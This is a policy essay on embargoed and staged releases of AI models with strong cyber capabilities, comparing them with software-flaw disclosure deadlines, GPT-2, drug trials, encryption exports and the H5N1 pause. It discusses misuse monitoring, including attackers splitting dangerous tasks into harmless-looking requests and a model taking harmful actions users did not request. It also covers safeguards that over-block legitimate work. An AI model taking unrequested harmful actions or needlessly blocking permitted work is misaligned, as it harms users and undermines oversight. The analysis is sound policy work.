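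An embargo also fails if the public gets the model before the safeguards or repairs are ready. Suppose Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely on release day. With 63-day repairs and a four-month average wait for attackers, Commey's formula gives defenders a 51% chance of having finished a typical repair in the 63 days since Mythos Preview.

Better models also find flaws that remain after earlier rounds of repair, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in Mozilla's scanning. Anthropic reports that every other frontier model tested by an unnamed security firm had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

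In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were the most capable models for cybersecurity that the company had released. Paying users got them with no reported head start for defenders. OpenAI may have judged that Daybreak users were already well equipped, since GPT-6 Cyber had come out 12 days earlier. OpenAI's safeguards still have to prevent attackers from exploiting any vulnerabilities that the new models can find and older ones could not.

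Developers have an obvious commercial reason to end an embargo early. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was also raising money. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, but it is a reason to set the standard for release well before the launch date. If testing is unfinished, the developer could release the model without tools or internet access and add them later, since many of the most damaging actions require both.

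### What continues after release

The developer must keep watching a released model, because users will try things that testers did not. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools for harmful actions the user didn't request, and says this takes a significant amount of computing power. It can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers potentially high risk. This is a useful middle step between doing nothing and closing an account that may belong to an honest researcher.

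Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse across several requests, because an attacker can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests. This requires records of past requests, so most Fable 5.2 customers have to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. That is a problem for banks and others with confidential data. Anthropic is testing an alternative with companies including Stripe and Salesforce: automated monitoring of records that stay in the customer's own systems. Until they adopt it, eligible customers may keep no records, which leaves a temporary gap in monitoring.

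Monitoring is only useful if the results reach people who can act on them. A developer should report serious incidents to the authorities and warn affected software makers. The report should identify the model version and the safeguard that failed. The developer should also reconsider the release when important new evidence arrives. UK AISI's fuller account of Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, for example, came out 25 days after the model's release. OpenAI could have stated in advance what kind of finding would lead it to restrict the model again.

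A developer must be able to withdraw access to a model in practice. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, which showed that a company can do this with a hosted model. Withdrawal is harder once customers depend on the service. TecAdmin lists the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2 as 9 November 2027, and customers can also reach the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A commitment to keep a model available until a set date needs an exception for safety, and the developer must be able to cut off access through resellers as quickly as through its own website.

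The developer also has to protect the model from imitation, because it can't withdraw a copy someone else has trained. Anthropic says the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduce the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. A copier that didn't change its methods would need 10 to 100 times as much effort to collect the same amount of data. That could add useful months of delay, though a well-funded copier might pay the extra cost.

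#### Correcting safeguards that block legitimate work

Developers often release a model with safeguards that are too strict and loosen them as they learn more. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, someone who runs four sessions each working day would be blocked about once a week. A security researcher would be blocked much more often, because the average includes people who never ask about exploits.

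In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but that claim needs separate evidence, because a classifier that lets more dangerous requests through also blocks fewer requests. The developer should publish both the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of dangerous requests allowed.

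OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards with GPT-6.2. TecAdmin reports that, by the company's own account, they restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing. OpenAI had already warned that false alarms with GPT-6 Astra could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but through the API the task stops. This could waste hours if a company is running a long job overnight, so the model's developer should offer a quick way to appeal and track how many appeals succeed.

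### Why published weights can't be withdrawn

Almost all these duties depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. After an open-weight release, other people store complete copies on their own machines. The developer can delete the download page, change the licence and ask hosting companies to remove their copies, but attackers can keep using the ones they already have.

Before publishing weights, a developer needs evidence that the model's potential harm would be acceptable without its safeguards. Testers should remove the refusals, train the model further on the dangerous task and give it good tools, since anyone who can buy enough computing power can do the same. The developer also has to leave a margin for methods nobody has invented yet. A developer could still justify releasing a model that fails this test by showing that attackers already have another that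 is as capable at the dangerous work and as easy to obtain.

Z.ai ended GLM-5.3's short embargo by releasing the weights. Ament and colleagues demonstrated that the model can exploit newly published Firefox fixes, and Z.ai can't remove that ability from copies already downloaded. The remaining options fall to defenders, who can, for example, ship updates faster. Alibaba has so far withheld the weights of its newest model, Qwen4-Max, and offers it only through an API. A period of hosted use like this can reveal misuse while the developer can still respond, provided that the developer considers what it learns when deciding whether to release the weights.

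## How other staged releases for safety compare

Other fields have been temporarily holding back dangerous things for longer. Security researchers wait before publishing software flaws, drug companies before testing a medicine on people, and exporters of encryption before shipping it. OpenAI released a language model in stages in 2019, and virologists agreed to pause some of their bird flu research in 2012. In each case, somebody had to settle what starts the wait, who controls it, and what happens if it expires without a decision.

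### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, popularised a deadline of 90 days from the report. Project Zero controls the timing, and if the company has no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway.

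Landolt and colleagues describe the norm as 90 days with a possible 30-day extension. But under the rule that Project Zero followed from 2021 to November 2026, a company got the extra 30 days only if it patched the flaw in time. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company patched a flaw on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If the company had no patch by day 90, the team published that day. If a company asked for more time and would finish within another 14 days, the team could grant a grace period and publish on day 120. According to Willis (2021), the 30 days were for users to install the patch. An AI developer that copies only the 90 days therefore leaves out the time for installation.

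Companies mostly met Project Zero's 90-day deadline for fixing flaws. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws fixed within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. It had published only 60 without a patch, about 3% of the total. The team credits the deadline because companies had not responded the same way to other approaches its researchers had tried earlier.

#### Why an intermediate deadline can be best

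Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner who acts in the public interest by deciding how long to keep a software flaw secret, and a company that decides when to release a patch. The company pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm that attackers do to users, so it typically patches later than is best for society. Publishing the flaw at once informs attackers before a patch exists, while never publishing it lets the company delay even as some attackers find the flaw themselves. A deadline between these extremes pushes the company to patch sooner without revealing the flaw to attackers immediately.

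As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that patching a flaw in *t* days costs the company 8,100 / *t*, so faster work is more expensive. Users lose 1 per day while the flaw is secret, and 20 per day if it is public and has no patch. The company bears a quarter of users' losses, and users install the patch as soon as it is ready.

Without a deadline, the company's own cost of patching on day *t* is 8,100 / *t* + *t* / 4, which is lowest at 180 days. With a 90-day deadline, it patches on day 90, because waiting one more day would save it about 1 in patching costs but add 5 in losses from the published flaw. If the researcher publishes immediately, the company patches in 40 days, but its users lose 20 a day until then.

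The table shows the total cost to the company and its users. The middle column shows the cost if attackers find secret flaws more easily, so that users lose 4 per day before publication. The last column shows the cost if AI also cuts the cost of patching to a quarter.

| Policy | Original assumptions | Attackers find flaws more easily | Patching is also cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate publication | 1,006 | 1,006 | 503 |
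| 30-day deadline | 436 | 526 | 188 |
| 45-day deadline | 225 | 360 | 225 |
| 90-day deadline | 180 | 450 | 225 |
| Secrecy until the patch | 225 | 450 | 225 |

Of these options, 90 days is best under the original assumptions, and 45 days is best when attackers find flaws more easily. In that second case, a 30-day deadline is worse than a 45-day one because the company still takes 40 days to patch, leaving its users exposed to a public, unpatched flaw for ten days. The 30-day deadline is best only when patching also becomes cheaper. Whether shorter deadlines are wise therefore depends on whether AI has sped up repairs as well as attacks.

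Some researchers doubt that disclosure achieves much. Landolt and colleagues cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and publishing flaws makes software substantially better. They also cite Canann, in whose model disclosure is preferable only if attackers would attack anyway and enough users install patches.

#### How AI weakens the assumptions

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for disclosure deadlines to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the company must patch it before anyone else finds it, and users must have time to update before attackers can turn the patch into an exploit.

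More people now seem to be finding the same flaws. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Google's figure doesn't show what share of reports are duplicates. Both examples also involve only people who reported what they found, and nobody knows how many others found flaws without reporting them.

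The Linux flaw Dirty Frag is a more direct warning for anyone planning an embargo. Its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches together. Other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

Turning a patch into an exploit has also become much faster. Anand turned a patch for React, a widely used tool for building websites, into an exploit in 30 minutes with the help of a language model. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now treats the time from patch to exploitation as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model of how attackers behave.

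Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped the extra month for installation and the grace period. It has also stopped judging whether a flaw is fixed when deciding when to publish, partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce than one that depends on that judgement.

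Anthropic followed three days later with different rules. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, which can be extended by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Project Zero considers such a wait pointless because attackers can learn the details from the patch. That seems right for attackers with good models and some skill, but a full description could still save a less capable attacker some work.

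OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves the disclosure timeline open by default, on the grounds that its models may find more complex flaws that take longer to resolve. This is easier on maintainers, but it gives up the pressure that Arora and colleagues consider valuable.

Software companies told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that they might have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". His concern is plausible for open-source projects, which had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November.

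Anthropic has already had to extend its own disclosure deadline, giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Publishing so many unfixed flaws at once might have done more harm than waiting, but maintainers may now expect the next deadline to be extended too.

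### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abusive messages. That day the company released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version on 20 August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

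OpenAI set the timetable itself. In February it promised to discuss its approach again in six months, but did not promise to publish the full model by any date. If the company had done nothing further, the largest model would have stayed private.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes how the company watched online forums between stages for signs that people were planning to misuse the model, talked to other groups building similar models, and worked with outside researchers. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

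Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. OpenAI could not have got this comparison from a single release. However, credibility is only a rough guide to how much harm the text might do.

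Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text generated by the full model, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. There was therefore no ready defence equivalent to a patch for a software flaw.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract attention and of keeping the model from academics who could have studied it. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient that publishing it would help the public learn to distrust machine-written text, just as people are less easily fooled by altered photographs because they know how easy it is to alter one with Photoshop.

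By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI held back its full model for another 75 days. It could still use that time to inform its next decision, but anyone who wanted a comparable model could already download one.

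### Medicines

Before testing a new medicine on people in the United States, a drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 312.40 of the agency's regulations, the company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, or sooner if the agency gives permission.

If the FDA objects, it imposes a clinical hold, which reverses this default. The company has to answer the FDA's concerns and can't start the trial until the agency says it may proceed. Silence therefore lets a trial start only if the FDA has found no problem in the first 30 days.

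The regulations then describe three phases of trials:

- Phase 1 usually gives the medicine to between 20 and 80 people, mainly to study its side effects and how the body handles it.
- Phase 2 tests whether it works, and looks for common side effects, in up to several hundred patients.
- Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people and compares the benefits with the risks.

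After these trials, the company applies to sell the medicine. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, counted from 60 days after submission for drugs with a new active ingredient. A company may start a small trial if the FDA does not respond, but it may not sell a drug to millions of people until the FDA approves it, even if the review is late.

The American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy a model if the government's review ran late. The FDA applies a similar rule to a drug's first trial, but not to its general release. Under a scheme closer to the FDA's, a late review might let a developer admit a few more early users, but general release would still require a decision.

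Medicines also show why monitoring has to continue after release. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a 3,000-patient trial will have it (0.9999^3,000 = 0.74). Companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, but some problems still take years to emerge. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

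Phased drug trials limit harm because a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, so a trial with 50 volunteers puts about 50 people at risk. A model's user can harm people who never agreed to the test. One criminal among 50 early users could attack a hospital with thousands of patients. Limiting harm from a staged model release therefore requires vetting the early users as well as keeping their number small.

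### Encryption exports

US exporters of certain encryption products must ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to classify the products before shipping them. Under Section 740.17 of the Export Administration Regulations, exporters can ship to most private customers abroad 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless the bureau objects.

If the bureau needs more information, it can put the request on hold, and the days on hold don't count towards the 30. A company that knows only about the 30-day limit might plan for a month and wait much longer. A law on AI models would need to define when officials may pause the count, or its deadline could become meaningless.

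Companies can at least tell in advance from the rules which products need review. They can classify many ordinary products without waiting, but have to apply for more sensitive ones, such as powerful network equipment. Exporters of some products then send sales reports to the bureau and the NSA twice a year. The government's framework for AI models involves some of the same officials but gives companies outside the briefings no comparable guidance.

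Encryption review resembles the government's 30 days with a new model more than a defender-first window, because officials learn what a product can do but nobody uses the time to repair other software. The bureau can later stop further exports, but it can't retrieve a program from customers who already have it. Publicly available encryption source code is mostly exempt from these controls and needs at most an email notification. The White House framework leaves a similar gap by excluding open-weight models, so the strictest process applies to products whose makers keep the most control.

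### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States and Japan submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed around half of those with confirmed infections. Each group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The work could help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but it could also help someone make a virus that starts a pandemic.

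In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had no power to stop the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, but both delayed publication.

The board's plan would have given the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients, send the papers securely and stop them from spreading further. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and they favoured full publication after a delay. AI developers can avoid most of this problem by hosting the model themselves.

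Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and in March the board reconsidered them, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after which no authority could withdraw the information.

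On 20 January 2012, 39 flu scientists announced a separate, voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time for a public discussion of the benefits and risks.

The pause continued after the 60 days had passed. Its signatories had set an end date but hadn't said who would decide whether the discussion was finished, and governments were still writing their rules. The scientists ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, but only for countries that had settled the conditions for such work. Researchers in the United States, or with US funding, had to wait longer.

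The additional ten months were useful because the US government developed new rules for funding this kind of research. A short embargo can easily lengthen when, as here, its end really depends on agreement about the rules rather than on the announced date. The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work and most of the leading ones had signed.

### The five practices and AI models side by side

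The table separates trials from sales and the H5N1 papers from the research pause, because their defaults differ.

| Practice | What starts the clock | Who controls it | Default when time runs out | Can anyone reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, Project Zero | Report to the company | Project Zero | It publishes the details | No, but the company can still patch the flaw |
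| GPT-2 | OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI | None; six months led only to a review | No, but OpenAI could hold back larger versions |
| First human trial of a medicine | FDA receives the application | FDA | Trial may begin | Yes, FDA can stop it |
| Sale of a medicine | Application for approval | FDA | Company still may not sell | Largely, though harm to patients may last |
| Encryption exports | Complete classification request | Commerce Department, which can pause the count | Company may export | Only for future exports |
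| H5N1 papers | No formal clock | Journals and authors, with government advice | None | No |
| H5N1 research pause | Scientists' joint statement | The scientists who signed | None; the pause continued | Research could stop again, but knowledge would remain |
| AI models in 2026 | Usually access for selected users; under the US order, access for the government | Developer, sometimes with officials | Usually none stated | Yes for hosted access; no for published weights |

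### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Disclosure deadlines are the closest precedent for a defender-first window. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that defenders must make repairs before attackers get a substitute for the model, just as a company must patch a flaw before someone else independently rediscovers it. If AI makes rediscovery so common that a flaw is hard to keep secret for five days, a developer should also expect that, before the window ends, attackers will find some of the flaws its early users found.

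Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, which product is affected, who makes it, and when the disclosure deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It gives no technical details. Companies that build products on the affected code can then ask about the fix before their own users are at risk. AI developers could copy this practice almost unchanged. They could publish an embargo's start and end dates, and the kinds of software that early users are checking, without helping an attacker.

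Delaying a model's release deprives the public of more than delaying disclosure of a software flaw. Hardly anyone except attackers benefits from learning about a flaw before a patch is ready, whereas a general-purpose model can write software, help with research and answer ordinary questions. An embargo withholds all of these uses for as long as it lasts, even if the danger comes from one ability. Releasing a version without the dangerous functions reduces this loss, but researchers disclosing a software flaw have no equivalent option.

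A patch fixes one flaw, while a model can find flaws in thousands of products. Project Zero's deadline pressures the company that can write the patch, but the end of a model embargo pressures every software maker and maintainer, including many who have never had access to the model and some who can't respond however strong the pressure is.

The people who decide the timing also have different interests. Google's Project Zero does not earn more from a competitor's software by publishing a flaw early, although Google does sell competing products. An AI developer earns its income from the model whose release it is timing. The FDA's example suggests giving the decision to someone who doesn't sell the product, but the FDA can examine finished trials, while no test of a model covers everything users will try.

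Model weights are also easier to copy than medicines. A competitor needs a factory, materials and regulatory approval to sell a copy of a medicine, but anyone with published model weights needs only suitable computers to use them and can share identical copies. The instructions in the H5N1 papers could spread just as easily, but using them still required a specialised laboratory and considerable skill.

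Rivals matter more for AI than for medicines because an AI developer that waits can be overtaken by one that doesn't. A drug company's competitors must also run trials before selling in the United States, so none can get ahead by skipping them. Two graduates could end the GPT-2 embargo in practice by training their own version. Today's largest models cost far more to train, but rivals still catch up soon, and they may be subject to different laws.

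Medicine has the strictest default in the table, even though the FDA can stop sales. GPT-2 and the H5N1 papers could not be taken back once published, yet neither needed a US regulator's approval. For AI models, it would make more sense to base the default on how far a release can be reversed. If a review ran late, a developer with working safeguards and a tested way to withdraw access might release a hosted version but keep the weights private until the review was finished.
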